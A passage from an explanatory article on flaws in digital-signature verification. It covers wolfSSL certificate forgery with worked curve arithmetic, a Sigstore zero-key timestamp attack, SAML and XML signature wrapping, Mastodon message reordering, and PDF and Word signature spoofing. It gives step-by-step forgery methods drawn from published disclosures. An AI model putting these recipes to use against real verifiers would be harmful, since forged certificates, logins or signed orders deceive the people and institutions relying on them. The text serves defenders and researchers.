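where h is a hash that covers the message and Y is a point derived from the signer's identity, and accepts if the x-coordinate of J equals r. With s = 0, J is the zero point whatever is in the brackets. The code treated its x-coordinate as 0, so r = 0 passed. Anthropic's *Universal ECCSI signature forgery in wolfSSL wc_VerifyEccsiHash* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-5466, which the AI company's Claude model found by reading the code.

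The repair copied range checks that wolfSSL already had for ordinary ECDSA signatures. The library's programmers evidently knew the rule but had not applied it in this file.

### A missing hash

Claude also found a flaw, CVE-2026-5194, in how wolfSSL checked certificates. A forger could exploit it with values of r and s within the permitted range, so the test missing from Java would not have stopped the forgery. The following account comes from Anthropic's *Universal ECDSA certificate forgery for arbitrary hosts*.

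A certificate names the algorithm that the CA supposedly used to sign it, and the type of the CA's public key also indicates an algorithm. When wolfSSL verified the signature, it chose the hashing step from the named algorithm and the equation from the key type, but never checked that the two agreed.

A forger could write a certificate that listed Ed25519, the best-known EdDSA scheme, as its signature algorithm and named a CA with an ECDSA key as its issuer. Ed25519 does its hashing during verification, so wolfSSL skipped the separate hashing step and left a hash of length zero. Because the CA had an ECDSA key, wolfSSL then ran the ECDSA check and read the empty hash as e = 0.

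With e = 0 the first term of the usual sum vanishes, and the verifier computes only (r/s)Q. A forger can choose r and s to suit this:

1. Pick any number k and compute the point kQ, which takes only the CA's public key.
2. Let r be the x-coordinate of kQ.
3. Let s = r/k.

Then r/s = k, so the verifier computes kQ. The x-coordinate is r by construction, and the check passes.

On the toy curve, the CA's public key might be Q = (0, 6), which is 7G. The forger picks k = 2 and adds Q to itself to get 14G = (9, 1), so r = 9. Then s = 9/2, which is 9 × 10 = 90, or 14 modulo 19. The verifier divides 9 by 14 by multiplying 9 by 15, the inverse of 14, and gets 135, or 2 modulo 19. It then computes 2Q = (9, 1) and accepts the signature because the x-coordinate, 9, equals r.

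If the verifier had hashed the certificate and obtained a nonzero value such as 5, the first term would not have been zero. Modulo 19, 5/14 is 5 × 15 = 75, which reduces to 18. The verifier would then have computed 18G + 14G = 32G = 13G = (16, 4) and rejected the signature.

The forged pair is a valid ECDSA signature on a message whose hash is 0. The CA would have produced the same pair by signing such a message with the nonce kd, because s = (0 + rd)/(kd) = r/k. This is harmless in normal use because nobody can find a message that hashes to 0. The security of ECDSA therefore depends on the verifier computing the hash itself, and in wolfSSL the certificate could turn that step off.

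Because r and s don't depend on the certificate's text, a forger could compute one pair for a CA and attach it to as many certificates as they liked. Anthropic gives DigiCert's Global Root G3, a widely trusted root, as an example of a CA that an attacker could have impersonated. The main danger was fake websites, as with eMudhra's weak keys. But a program that used wolfSSL to check signed files might also have accepted a certificate that named a court as the owner of the forger's key.

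As in CurveBall, the verifier let an untrusted certificate determine part of the calculation. Anthropic proposed rejecting certificates whose stated algorithm does not match the CA's key, and refusing an empty hash in the ECDSA code. Either check would block the forgery. wolfSSL released a patch on 8 April 2026, thirteen days after receiving the report.

### A public key of zero

Sigstore is an open-source system for signing software without long-lived keys. A programmer logs in with an account, such as GitHub or email, and Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the account to a new key. The programmer signs a program and throws the private key away. Users may check the signature months later, so they need evidence that it existed before the certificate expired. That evidence can be a timestamp, which is a signed statement from an independent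 service that it received certain data at a certain time.

On 3 December 2026, Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed that an attacker could keep using one of these certificates indefinitely. This was possible because Sigstore accepted the zero point (the "identity point") as an Ed25519 public key, a flaw the security company had found with an AI-driven scanner.

An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R and a number S. The verifier accepts it if

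SG = R + hA

where A is the public key and h is a hash of R, A and the message. Normally h changes with the message, so a signature fits only one. But if A is the zero point, hA is zero whatever h is, and the equation reduces to SG = R. Anyone can choose a number S and compute R from it. The resulting signature is 64 bytes long and fits every message.

The zero point is the public key for the private number 0, which makes it even worse than eMudhra's key 4. In most systems, people who register such a key only make their own signatures easy to forge. But in Sigstore, an attacker who had stolen someone's login token could get a certificate that tied the victim's name to the zero key. If the CA asked for proof that the applicant held the private key, the fixed signature would pass that check too.

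Even with an ordinary key, the attacker could have used the stolen token to sign malicious programs for ten minutes. After that, the key should be useless. The attacker could still sign another program with it, but that program would need a new signature, which the timestamp service would correctly date after the ten minutes had ended.

With the zero key, the same signature works for every program. A Sigstore timestamp covers the signature, so the attacker only has to get it timestamped once, during the ten minutes when the certificate is valid. Months later, they can attach the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a program that did not exist when the timestamp was made. The signature is valid for the new program, the timestamp is valid for the signature, and the date falls within the certificate's ten minutes.

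Chainguard says that neither the odd key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own. The timestamp service correctly recorded when it received the signature. Sigstore's error was to treat the program as equally old, which is reasonable only if a signature can match only one program. The key check is harder to excuse, because Sigstore let a stranger with a stolen token choose the key to go under someone else's name.

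Rejecting the zero point would have prevented this attack. So would a timestamp that covered the program's hash along with the signature, because an old timestamp would not have matched a new program. A thorough key check also has to reject a few other points on the Ed25519 curve. One of them gives the zero point when doubled. If that point is the key A, hA is zero whenever h is even, so a fixed signature is valid for at least half of all messages. A forger could make small changes to a program until the signature was valid for it.

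When the earlier Java flaw became public, Chainguard's *Is Sigstore susceptible to psychic signatures?* found that Sigstore was safe because it was written in Go, whose cryptographic libraries did not have the bug. That flaw involved zeros in the signature, while the zero in 2026 was in the key.

Chainguard reported the new flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python versions the same day, but each user still has to install them. If an attacker obtained a certificate for the zero key before the fix, an AI agent that installs updates using an old verifier may accept whatever the attacker signs with that certificate.

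## How can a valid XML signature cover different text from the text a program reads?

A verifier can check a signature correctly and still let a forgery through if the program that called it then reads a different part of the file. The best-known cases involve XML, a text format that stores a document as a tree of labelled parts called elements. With older signature formats, software hashes the whole document and attaches a signature at the end. Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues point out in *On Breaking SAML* (2012) that XML signatures are more flexible. A signature can cover any element, and both the signature and the signed element can sit in many places. A file with a valid signature may therefore contain a lot of text that nobody signed.

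Most of the known flaws are in software for SAML, an XML format in which one system sends another a signed statement of who a user is. Companies use it for single sign-on. An employee logs in once to a central server, which issues signed statements that the payroll, email and other applications accept. Each statement usually travels through the employee's browser, so only the signature stops the employee from editing it.

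### How the signature finds its text

Each SAML statement (an "assertion", in SAML's vocabulary) has an identifier, such as "123". The login server doesn't sign the statement directly. It writes a small block that contains the statement's identifier and hash, and it signs that block. The verifier then works in four steps:

1. It reads the identifier in the block and searches the file for the element that has it.
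2. It removes the signature from that element, since a signature can't be part of the text it covers, and canonicalizes the rest, for example by putting attributes into a standard order.
3. It hashes the result and compares it with the hash in the block.
4. It canonicalizes the block and checks the login server's signature on it.

The third step connects the statement to the block, and the fourth connects the block to the login server's key. If a forger can make the two steps use different blocks, the program can accept a forged statement.

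In most SAML software, the verifier then returns only "valid" or "invalid". The application still needs the username, so it searches the file again. It might look for the first statement in the file or the one at a particular place in the tree. In an ordinary file, it finds the same element the verifier found.

### From alice to admin

Suppose an employee with the username "alice" wants to enter the payroll system as its administrator. She logs in normally, and her browser receives a file with one statement. The statement has the identifier 123, names the user as "alice" and carries a valid signature.

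Before passing the file on, she moves this statement further down and puts a new, unsigned one in its place. The new statement has the identifier 456 and names the user as "admin".

The verifier finds the signature, which covers element 123. It searches for that element and finds the original statement, which is unchanged, so the hash matches. The signature on the block is also correct, so the verifier returns "valid". The payroll system then takes the first statement in the file, reads "admin", and logs alice in as the administrator.

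The signature check never failed. Somorovsky and colleagues note that this is always true of signature wrapping, so they define a successful attack by what the application does, regardless of the verifier's result.

Court orders in XML would be open to the same attack. An attacker would need only one genuine order, perhaps about a parking fine, to forge an order to freeze an account.

### The discovery in 2005

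*XML Signature Element Wrapping Attacks and Countermeasures* (McIntosh and Austel, 2005) gave the first detailed examples of this problem. In its main example, a customer sends a signed request for the price of IBM shares. An attacker moves the request into an invented element called "Wrapper", which the receiving software ignores, and adds a new request for "MBI". The signature still verifies for the original request, so the service may accept the new one as the customer's.

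An attacker can also use the trick to hide signed text from the service. Another example message includes an optional reply address, which is signed. If the attacker moves the address into the wrapper, the service acts as if the customer never gave one and replies over the connection the request came from.

XML's designers meant signed elements to be movable. A company can copy a signed element from another company's document into its own and the signature stays valid, which is useful when several firms handle the same order. The signature protects the element's name, attributes and contents, but typically not its position. McIntosh and Austel recommended that the receiver require a signature over the element at the exact place where the application will look. For optional elements, they also wanted the signer to include the position in the signature.

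People who wrote the standards knew about the problem. In a June message to McIntosh, Nadalin (2005) discussed where to put a warning that references by identifier do not protect an element's location. Other researchers soon proposed a repair that recorded the signed element's neighbours, but Gajek, Liao and Schwenk built altered documents that got past it. SAML requires signatures to use references by identifier.

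### Eleven of fourteen

Seven years after the IBM paper, Somorovsky and colleagues reported tests of 14 SAML products and libraries. Eleven were vulnerable to wrapping, including Salesforce, an IBM security appliance and OpenSAML, a library used in the software kit for Switzerland's electronic identity card. Another resisted wrapping but accepted some unsigned statements. Only Microsoft SharePoint 2010 and SimpleSAMLphp withstood every test.

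An attacker needed only one signed statement, even an expired one about the attacker's own account. Encrypting the connection didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker received the statement legitimately.

Several obvious defences were weak, including signing the whole message to leave no room for unsigned text. Three of the vulnerable products did this. The whole message was itself an element with an identifier, so the researchers could build a new message around a forged statement, put the complete original inside it, and still have the signature verify.

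OpenSAML had stricter checks. It required the statement it read to have the same identifier as the signed one, and it rejected files in which two elements shared an identifier. But it relied on another library, Xerces, to find duplicates, and a bug made Xerces miss them in parts of the file where the format allows any content. The researchers could therefore give the genuine and forged statements the same identifier. The C++ version of Xerces returned the first element with that identifier and the Java version returned the last, so the researchers had to arrange the file differently for each.

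Salesforce responded to the original attack by rejecting any file with more than one statement. The researchers examined the repair by hand and could not break it. A few months later, a program they had written to generate wrapped files got past the repair by hiding the genuine statement in a field meant for the intended recipient's address. Salesforce then added another defence, without revealing how it worked, and this stopped all of the researchers' attacks.

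### Two parsers in one library

In the alice example, the verifier and the application read the same tree but select different elements. A mismatch can also occur within the verifier if it uses two parsers that build different trees from the same bytes.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, came across such a case while deciding whether to adopt ruby-saml, a popular Ruby library. It was considering the switch because researchers had found flaws in its own SAML code. Then, in September 2024, a serious wrapping flaw in ruby-saml became public. Carion's *Ruby-SAML pwned by XML signature wrapping attacks* lists GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, among those affected. GitHub invited selected outside researchers to examine the library before going further.

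According to GitHub's *Sign in as anyone*, an outside researcher called ahacker1 and one of the company's own staff both noticed that ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, during the same signature check. It divided the work between them as follows:

| What the library needed | Parser that supplied it |
|---|---|
| The statement to be hashed | Nokogiri |
| The hash it should match | REXML |
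| The block that the login server signed | Nokogiri |
| The signature on that block | REXML |

Suppose a forger can write a file in which the two parsers find different signature elements. Nokogiri finds the genuine one, which contains the block that the login server signed. REXML finds a fake one, which contains the hash of a forged statement and a copy of the genuine signature value.

The library then makes two checks, and both succeed. It checks the genuine block against the genuine signature. It also hashes the forged statement and compares the result with the hash in the fake element, which matches because the forger calculated it. But the login server never signed that hash, and the library doesn't compare the forged statement with the hash the server did sign.

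ahacker1 was the first to write a file that did this, and the GitHub researcher soon produced another with the help of a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of odd inputs. The flaws became CVE-2025-25291 and CVE-2025-25292. PortSwigger's *SAML roulette* describes how that company's researchers had found them too, and had used them to gain administrator access to GitLab Enterprise without an account.

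Parsers disagree like this because XML has many rarely used features, and programmers make different mistakes with them. A 2021 investigation at the messaging company Mattermost helped inspire ahacker1. Mattermost's *Securing XML implementations across the web* shows that older versions of REXML could read a document differently after saving it. In one example, the first element inside a document was Y before REXML saved it and Z when REXML read it again, because REXML had written mismatched quotation marks around one obscure declaration.

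Removing one of the parsers would have been the obvious fix, but it would also have broken programs that depended on the library. GitHub argues that the more fundamental mistake was failing to link the two comparisons. ruby-saml had already extracted the signed block to check its signature. If it had also taken the expected hash from that block, this attack would have failed even with two parsers.

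GitHub received the first report on 4 November 2024. Eight days later, the second exploit bypassed the planned fix, and a corrected version did not come out until 12 March 2025.

### The fix that left both parsers in place

The March fix came in two versions of ruby-saml, 1.12.4 and 1.18.0. Version 1.12.4 rejected malformed XML and the type of declaration used in PortSwigger's exploit, but it still split the check between REXML and Nokogiri. In December 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) described the fix in 1.12.4 as incomplete and recommended upgrading to 1.18.0, which did not have the new flaw.

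Zakhar Fedotkin of PortSwigger developed the new attack and presented it at the Black Hat Europe conference that month. PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* describes three techniques, two of which make the parsers interpret the same well-formed XML differently.

The first, attribute pollution, uses the prefixes that XML documents put before names to show which vocabulary they come from. An element can have both an "ID" attribute and a "samlp:ID" attribute, because the prefix makes the names different. But when a program looks up "ID", some parsers ignore the prefix and return only one of the two. If an element named "samlp:Response" has the ID "1" and the samlp:ID "2", REXML returns 2. Nokogiri's underlying library, libxml2, returns whichever attribute comes first, so it can return 1. Since a signature refers to its text by identifier, the parsers can identify different elements as the signed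 one.

The second technique, namespace confusion, makes a signature visible to only one parser. XML reserves certain attribute names for declaring which vocabulary an element belongs to. REXML mishandled one combination of these names and treated an attribute as a declaration when Nokogiri did not. A forger could use this to stop REXML from identifying a genuine signature element as part of the signature vocabulary, so REXML would miss it.

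That got the forged statement past the check on the signed block, but the statement still had to match a hash. This hash was in a fake signature element inside the statement itself. The library normally removes the signature before hashing, but the fake one stayed in place, so the forger needed a text that contained its own hash. Finding one is impractical for a modern hash function.

Fedotkin's third technique, void canonicalization, avoids the problem by making the library hash empty text. The rules for canonicalizing XML do not handle vocabulary declarations that use relative addresses, which make sense only in relation to another address. libxml2 reports an error when a declaration contains one. Nokogiri ignored this error and returned empty text, which the library hashed as if it were the statement. The hash of empty text is a fixed value that anyone can look up, so the forger writes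 that value into the fake signature and the comparison succeeds whatever the statement contains.

wolfSSL's missing hash had much the same effect, since there too an untrusted file could determine whether the verifier hashed its contents. PortSwigger calls the result a "Golden SAML Response", because the forger can change the username as often as they like without having to recalculate anything.

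The forger still needs something that the login server has signed. PortSwigger considers this a bigger obstacle than the 2012 study suggested, because outsiders rarely have an account on the login server they want to attack and most applications accept each statement only once. Its solution is to use any XML document signed with the same key. Many large login services publish a signed description of their settings that anyone can download, so an attacker needs neither an account nor a stolen statement. Somorovsky and colleagues had already used such a file against one toolkit in 2012.

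Fedotkin demonstrated the full attack on a copy of GitLab and reports using it against a large online service that PortSwigger does not name. The canonicalization trick also worked on the PHP libraries php-saml and xmlseclibs, but not on the XMLSec Library or Shibboleth's xmlsectool.

### The simple version in 2026

A simpler attack was possible against OneUptime, an open-source program for monitoring websites and servers, which made almost the same mistake as in the alice example. It used one library to check the first signature in the file and another to read the email address from the first statement. OSV's *CVE-2026-34840* (2026) explains that an attacker could put an unsigned statement ahead of the signed one and log in under any identity.

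authentik, open-source login software that can also accept statements from other login servers, had to fix the problem twice in one year. OSV's *CVE-2026-25922* (2026) dates the first flaw to 12 February and rates it 8.8 out of 10. Again, an attacker could insert a forged statement before the signed one. The flaw depended on the configuration, and authentik's *CVE-2026-25922* suggested turning on a check of the signature over the whole response as one workaround.

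About three months later, authentik disclosed a second wrapping flaw in *CVE-2026-47201*. The software still assumed that the signature it had verified covered the statement it then read. This flaw also affected systems that relied on a signature over the whole response, so the setting recommended in February would not have protected them.

In August, the same type of flaw turned up in Net::SAML2, a Perl library. It took the username and other details from the first match anywhere in the file, whether or not the signature covered it. Administrators could tell the library which CA to trust, but OSV's *CVE-2026-18092* (2026) notes that this did not prevent the attack. The signature did come from a trusted login server, but it covered different text from the text the library used. Every version before 0.86 was affected, so this was probably an old mistake that nobody had noticed.

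*SAML's rough quarter* (WorkOS, 2026) compares the OneUptime flaw with the first authentik flaw and concludes that the problem is structural, because two separate teams made essentially the same mistake. WorkOS sells a competing login product, so it has an interest in making SAML look difficult. But the Net::SAML2 flaw and the second authentik flaw, both made public after WorkOS wrote this, support its conclusion.

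### Turning an undo inside out

Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers that send posts and actions to one another. The servers use JSON-LD for these messages instead of XML. JSON-LD is a way of writing linked facts in the JSON data format.

Software can convert a JSON-LD message into a list of three-part facts, such as "action 2, undoes, action 1". Mastodon checked signatures over a canonicalized list of these facts, but it used the layout of the original message to choose what to do, carrying out whichever action was at the top. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-P2DWB2SK* describes how an attacker could exploit this difference. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the flaw by reading the code.

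Suppose a Mastodon user named Alice shares a post and then undoes the share. Her server sends her followers a signed message with "undo" at the top and the original "share" inside it. One of the followers rearranges the message so that "share" is at the top and "undo" is in a labelled group of facts further down. Mastodon's canonicalization code discarded the labels on such groups, so the rearranged message would produce exactly the same list of facts, and Alice's signature would still verify. A server that received it would share the post again in her name.

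The damage was limited, because the attacker could only make Alice share something that she had already shared and withdrawn. OSV's *CVE-2026-46349* (2026) rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10. Doyensec, the security firm that checked Claude's finding, calculated the same score but called the severity high, because the attack completely bypassed a signature check. For an AI that obeys signed orders, the high severity rating seems more accurate. If a court lifted a freeze on an account with an order that included the original freeze order, the same rearrangement could turn the new order back into an order to freeze the account.

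Doyensec advised against keeping the labels, which would have been the cleanest repair, because the change would alter the hashes of signed messages, and servers could not verify one another's signatures until all of them had upgraded. It instead recommended rejecting signed messages that contain labelled groups, which Mastodon's own software never produces. The need to stay compatible with existing software also ruled out a more thorough fix in ruby-saml.

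Mastodon needed two similar repairs that year. OSV's *CVE-2026-48028* (2026) describes a flaw that let attackers remove entries from a signed message without invalidating the signature. NVD's *CVE-2026-50128* concerns a property listing the websites that may credit a user as an author. Mastodon's programmers had defined the property's name incorrectly, so the signature did not protect the list and an attacker could change it.

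### A bad standard or bad libraries?

Carion blames both the SAML specification and the "credulous engineers that implement it". Each half of that has evidence behind it.

The main argument against the standard is that many programmers have independently made the same mistake. They have made it in Java, PHP, Ruby, Perl and other languages since at least 2012, when 11 of 14 products failed, and carelessness alone is a poor explanation for that. SAML requires references by identifier, allows several statements in one message and leaves places in the file where almost any content may go, all of which help a forger. GitHub's researcher says it is probably best to disregard the specifications, because following them does not help programmers build secure software.

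But no standard required ruby-saml's programmers to use two parsers, or Nokogiri's to return empty text after an error. Some software resisted the attacks, so a safe implementation was possible. SimpleSAMLphp passed the 2012 tests because it took each statement out of the file, verified it separately and read the username from that same copy. However, Somorovsky and colleagues say that it placed extra requirements on the messages it accepted and so worked with fewer login servers.

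The standard seems more to blame for how common the flaw is, while the libraries explain why particular products had it. Neither explanation covers Mastodon, which used a different format and had the same problem. Its verifier, like those in the vulnerable SAML software, did not indicate to the rest of the program which text it had verified. The SAML verifiers typically returned "valid" or "invalid", and Mastodon's returned the account that had signed, so the rest of the program had to work out what the signer had approved.

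WorkOS suggests that companies consider OpenID Connect, a newer login standard that does not use XML, for new systems. That would remove the risks that come from XML's complexity. But a court would still be at risk if its software verified one version of an order and acted on another, whatever the order's format.

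## Can a signed PDF or office document show words its signer never approved?

Many governments publish official documents as signed PDFs. Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues note in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (2019) that a new Austrian law becomes legally valid when the government announces it in a signed PDF. Their paper was the first of several in which researchers at Ruhr University Bochum changed what signed documents displayed while the signatures still verified. The researchers tested software as it stood between 2018 and 2022, so their counts don't show which programs are safe today.

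### A signature over a range of bytes

A PDF consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and blocks of text, followed by a table that lists where each object begins. A trailer at the end gives the position of the table. A viewer reads the trailer first, then the table, then the objects.

A program can change a PDF without altering its existing bytes by making an *incremental update*. It appends new objects, a new cross-reference table and a new trailer, and the viewer then displays the new version of any object that appears twice. Signing software uses an incremental update to add the signature, along with a field called ByteRange that lists which bytes the signature covers.

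The range has two parts, with a gap between them for the signature. Suppose a signed court order is 10,000 bytes long and its ByteRange is [0 2000 4000 6000]. The signer hashed 2,000 bytes from position 0 and 6,000 bytes from position 4,000. The signature occupies the 2,000 bytes in between.

If someone appends 500 bytes to this file, the hash stays the same and the signature still verifies. The format is designed to allow this. When two companies sign a contract in turn, the second company's software has to append its signature after the part that the first company signed. People may also need to fill in forms or add comments. The viewing software therefore has to determine whether the appended bytes change anything important, because the signature check doesn't cover them.

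### Three attacks on ordinary signatures

Mladenov and colleagues tested 22 desktop viewers and eight online validation services, which check an uploaded file and report whether its signature is valid. The attacks required only one genuine signed PDF. According to Ruhr University Bochum, the researchers changed the amount due on a signed invoice to a refund of one trillion dollars.

| Attack | Viewers fooled (of 22) | Online services fooled (of 8) |
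|---|---|---|
| Universal signature forgery | 4 | 0 |
| Incremental saving | 11 | 5 |
| Signature wrapping | 17 | 2 |
| At least one of these | 21 | 6 |

The only viewer that withstood every attack was an old Linux version of Adobe Reader, last updated in 2013. Two services were not fooled, but one of them also rejected genuine documents, so the researchers couldn't evaluate it.

Universal signature forgery removes information that the verifier needs. In Adobe Acrobat Reader DC, deleting the ByteRange left the program with no range to hash, but it displayed "Signed and all signatures are valid" instead of an error, whatever the document now contained. The program resisted both of the other attacks, so a single missing check was enough to defeat its signature verification.

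The incremental saving attack appends new text to a signed PDF. The simplest version worked on only two viewers, because most checked for later changes. But many checked only for a new cross-reference table or trailer. When the researchers left these out, the viewers, which were designed to open damaged files, filled in the missing parts and displayed the new text. Some other viewers required every update to contain a signature, but they accepted a copy of the old one, even though it covered only the old text.

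Signature wrapping, already familiar from XML, makes the gap bigger. In the example, an attacker moves the last 6,000 signed bytes to position 12,000 and writes a new ByteRange, [0 2000 12000 6000], into the gap. The verifier hashes the same bytes in the same order, so the signature is valid. The gap is now 10,000 bytes long, and the attacker can add new objects there.

The viewer finds text using a table, and the signed trailer gives that table's position, say 9,500. The attacker can't change that number, but position 9,500 now lies inside the gap, so the attacker puts a new table there that leads the viewer to unsigned text. A single altered file fooled 14 of the viewers.

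Mladenov and colleagues blamed PDF viewers for tolerating malformed files and the PDF standard for not explaining how to verify a signature. They proposed a strict procedure in which the signed range must run from the first byte of the file to the last, except for a gap that contains only the digits of the signature. This would stop all three attacks, but if two companies had signed a contract, it would also reject the first signature, because that signature doesn't cover the second one.

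The online services are closer than desktop viewers to what an AI would use, because a program can call them automatically. They returned a report on the signature without displaying the document. DocuSign, a large electronic-signature company, ran the only service vulnerable to both the incremental saving and wrapping attacks. Version 5.2 of another tool, DSS, reported that the signature covered the "Full PDF" even after the researchers had appended new content. None of the attacks worked on version 5.3.1.

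### Text planted before signing

Most vendors drew up lists of objects that an update must not contain, such as new pages, instead of adopting the strict procedure. Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, got around these lists by assuming that the attacker helps prepare the document, as a lawyer might when drafting an order for a judge to sign. The lawyer hides extra text in the draft, the judge signs what is visible, and the lawyer then appends an update that reveals the hidden text.

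An attacker can cover a paragraph with a picture before the document is signed. After the signing, the attacker adds an update that redefines the picture as metadata, which viewers don't display, so the paragraph appears. This worked on 12 of the 29 viewers tested.

An attacker can also replace a font. The researchers made a font that displayed the account number US90 5628 3174 5628 3174 as US01 2345 6789 2345 6789. The characters in the file did not change, so a language model given the extracted text would read the signed number, while a person would see the other one. Attacks that replaced fonts or the visible contents of form fields worked on 16 viewers.

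The most flexible method is to put two complete versions of the content in the file but list only one in the PDF's cross-reference table. In one example, the first version promised the signer a reward and the second told the reader "You are fired." An update made after signing adds no new text and only changes which version the table points to. This method also worked on 16 viewers.

Of the 29 viewers, 16 were vulnerable to at least one of these attacks, including Adobe Acrobat and Foxit Reader. Another ten were partly vulnerable because they displayed the same warning after an attack as after a legitimate second signature, so a user couldn't tell the two apart. The count of 29 includes some products once for each operating system, so it isn't directly comparable with the 22 from 2019. The researchers left out online services because a result of "valid" doesn't show whether a reader would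 see the hidden text.

The 2019 attacks mostly relied on malformed files, but these updates followed the PDF standard. Mainka and colleagues conclude that a viewer must choose between following the standard and being secure, but Adobe's repair suggests that the choice is less stark. Its software now compares the document with and without the update, which should let it accept a second signature and still detect changes to the text.

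LibreOffice, a free office suite, had treated a signature as invalid only if someone changed the signed bytes. That was a defensible reading of what a signature protects, so the researchers had to persuade its developers to also reject updates that altered the content. On 7 December 2020, seven months after reporting the flaws, the researchers retested all 26 affected programs. Fifteen were fixed and 11 were not, including five that had received no update. The makers of four products never replied.

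### Comments that look like printed text

The first person to sign a PDF can *certify* it, which means choosing one of three levels of changes that others may make later. Level 1 allows no changes, level 2 allows filling in forms and adding signatures, and level 3 also allows annotations, such as comments and highlighting. The US Government Publishing Office uses certified PDFs for official publications.

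In *Breaking the Specification* (2021), Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues attacked levels 2 and 3 using only the kinds of changes each level permits. At level 3, they covered the price per share in a contract with an annotation that read $100,000,000 and looked like part of the page. The attack worked on 15 of 26 PDF viewers, and seven more displayed only a general notice that something had changed.

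At level 2, an attacker can add a signature instead. The signature's box can be anywhere on the page and contain any text or picture. The attacker can sign with a homemade certificate that nobody trusts. This attack worked on eight viewers and partly worked on three. When the researchers also used bugs in the viewers to hide their changes, the totals rose to 18 viewers for the annotation attack and 15 for the signature attack. They did not test online validation services.

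The researchers found weaknesses in all but two of the 26 programs. Those two, both for Mac, did not support the standard properly and rejected even changes that the certifier had allowed.

Rohlmann and colleagues point out that an annotation can look exactly like the original text, and they found no warning about this in the standard or its guidelines. They make these points under the heading "It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature", in reply to the argument that anyone who permits comments has accepted the risk. Most viewers listed annotations in a side panel, but users had to open it themselves.

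Other problems lay in the viewers. An attacker could often remove an annotation from the side panel by deleting the field that specified its type. Eleven of the 26 programs also failed to enforce the permission levels correctly, so some accepted annotations that the document's certifier had forbidden.

Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice released fixes in late 2020 and early 2021, and the researchers joined the effort to revise the PDF standard. A court order with one signer doesn't need to allow updates after signing. If an AI's verifier rejected every PDF that contained data after the signed range, it would block the shadow attacks and both attacks on certified documents, because they all depend on an appended update.

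### The parts of a Word file that nobody signs

A modern Word document is a zip archive of many small files. One contains the main text, and others contain fonts, styles and comments. "Relationship" files list which of the others Word should load. *Every Signature is Broken* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2023) found that an Office signature covers the main text and the other files listed at the time of signing. But the signature protects only the existing entries in the relationship files, so a forger can add a new file and a new entry for it. The signature doesn't protect the file that declares the type of each of the others.

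An added file usually has no visible effect because the main text doesn't refer to it. The exception is people.xml, which is supposed to hold commenters' names. Word loads it even without a reference and displays whatever text it contains. The researchers filled it with text boxes on a white background, which covered the signed letter with a different one.

Two more attacks use the same gap in the standard, but they require the signer to sign a document the attacker prepared. In one, the attacker leaves the fonts or styles off the list before the victim signs, then adds altered versions afterwards. In the other, the attacker gets a signature on a file in the old .doc format, then copies the file and its signature into a new .docx file with any text they like.

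Microsoft's code contained two further flaws. Exploiting one required the user to click on an offer to repair the document. The other allowed the most powerful of the attacks. Office compared each file in the archive with a list of hashes, and it checked the signature, but it never checked that the signature covered the list. A forger could therefore take a valid XML signature from elsewhere, even from a SAML login statement, and attach it to their own document. The Ruby library ruby-saml had similarly failed to link its two checks.

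All five Windows versions that the researchers tested, from Office 2013 to Office 365, were vulnerable to every attack. The three Mac versions did not verify signatures at all and showed documents as protected by a signature even when the signature file was empty. OnlyOffice, a competing suite, was vulnerable to most of the attacks but did check that the signature covered the list of hashes.

In the Windows versions, an attacker could also change what a signed document showed without tampering with the file. If a document displays a picture from a web address, the signature covers only the address. Whoever controls the website can later replace a picture of one paragraph with a picture of another.

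As of October 2022, Microsoft had acknowledged the flaws and paid the researchers a bounty, but it disagreed with them about urgency. It had decided that the flaws did not need immediate attention and left open whether it would fix them later. OnlyOffice had not replied. Microsoft's decision is easier to defend for a letter between colleagues than for an order that a program will carry out on its own.

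### A format that signs almost everything

OpenDocument, the format used by LibreOffice and OpenOffice, also stores a document as a zip archive, but its standard requires the signature to cover everything except the signature file and a folder for external data. Rohlmann and colleagues note that attempts to add files after signing, or to plant hidden content beforehand, had failed against OpenDocument.

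In *Oops... Code Execution and Content Spoofing*, Rohlmann, Mainka and colleagues (2022) could forge the signing time of OpenDocument files in 16 of 18 applications. An attacker could use this to make an old court order look recent. Some programs also accepted signatures from untrusted keys. In a "double certificate" attack, the forger put two certificates in the file, so the program checked the signature with the forger's key but displayed the name from a trusted certificate.

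SC Magazine's *OpenOffice, LibreOffice impacted by digital signature spoofing vulnerabilities* lists fixes for these flaws in OpenOffice 4.1.11 and several LibreOffice releases, which the developers could make without changing the format. The attack through people.xml is harder to prevent because the Office standard allows someone to add a file after signing. Rohlmann and colleagues want the standard to forbid partial signatures. LibreOffice already warns of a signature problem whenever it opens a signed Word document, even a genuine one, because the signature is only partial.

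## How do certificate chains come to be trusted wrongly?

Even when the signature on a court order is correct and covers the whole text, the verifier still has to link the key to the court through a certificate chain. If the verifier skips one of the checks on that chain, a forger may be able to pose as the court with a key they made.

### Six checks

"Certificate validation" usually means the procedure in RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, as GitHub's *mTLS* (2023) explains. The chain of a real website shows what it involves. Mangum (2026), in *Your MCU Likely Escaped the eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, prints the three certificates that the author's own blog was sending to browsers in October 2026:

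| Holder | Issuer | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| danielmangum.com | YR1 | 24 August to 22 November 2026 |
| YR1 | Root YR | 3 September 2025 to 2 September 2028 |
| Root YR | ISRG Root X1 | 13 May 2026 to 2 September 2032 |

YR1, Root YR and ISRG Root X1 all belong to Let's Encrypt, a large CA. The server doesn't need to send ISRG Root X1, because browsers already have it as a trust anchor. The verifier has to check six things:

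1. The signature. YR1's public key must verify the signature on the blog's certificate, Root YR's key the one on YR1's, and so on.
2. The dates. A browser that received this chain on 23 November would have to reject it.
3. The names. The issuer named in each certificate must be the holder of the next. The first certificate must also name the website, or the court, that the program meant to deal with.
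4. The right to issue. A field called "basic constraints" states whether the holder is a CA. YR1 is one, and the owner of the blog is not.
5. The permitted uses. A certificate for web connections should not verify a signed program. A CA's certificate can also limit the names for which it may issue certificates.
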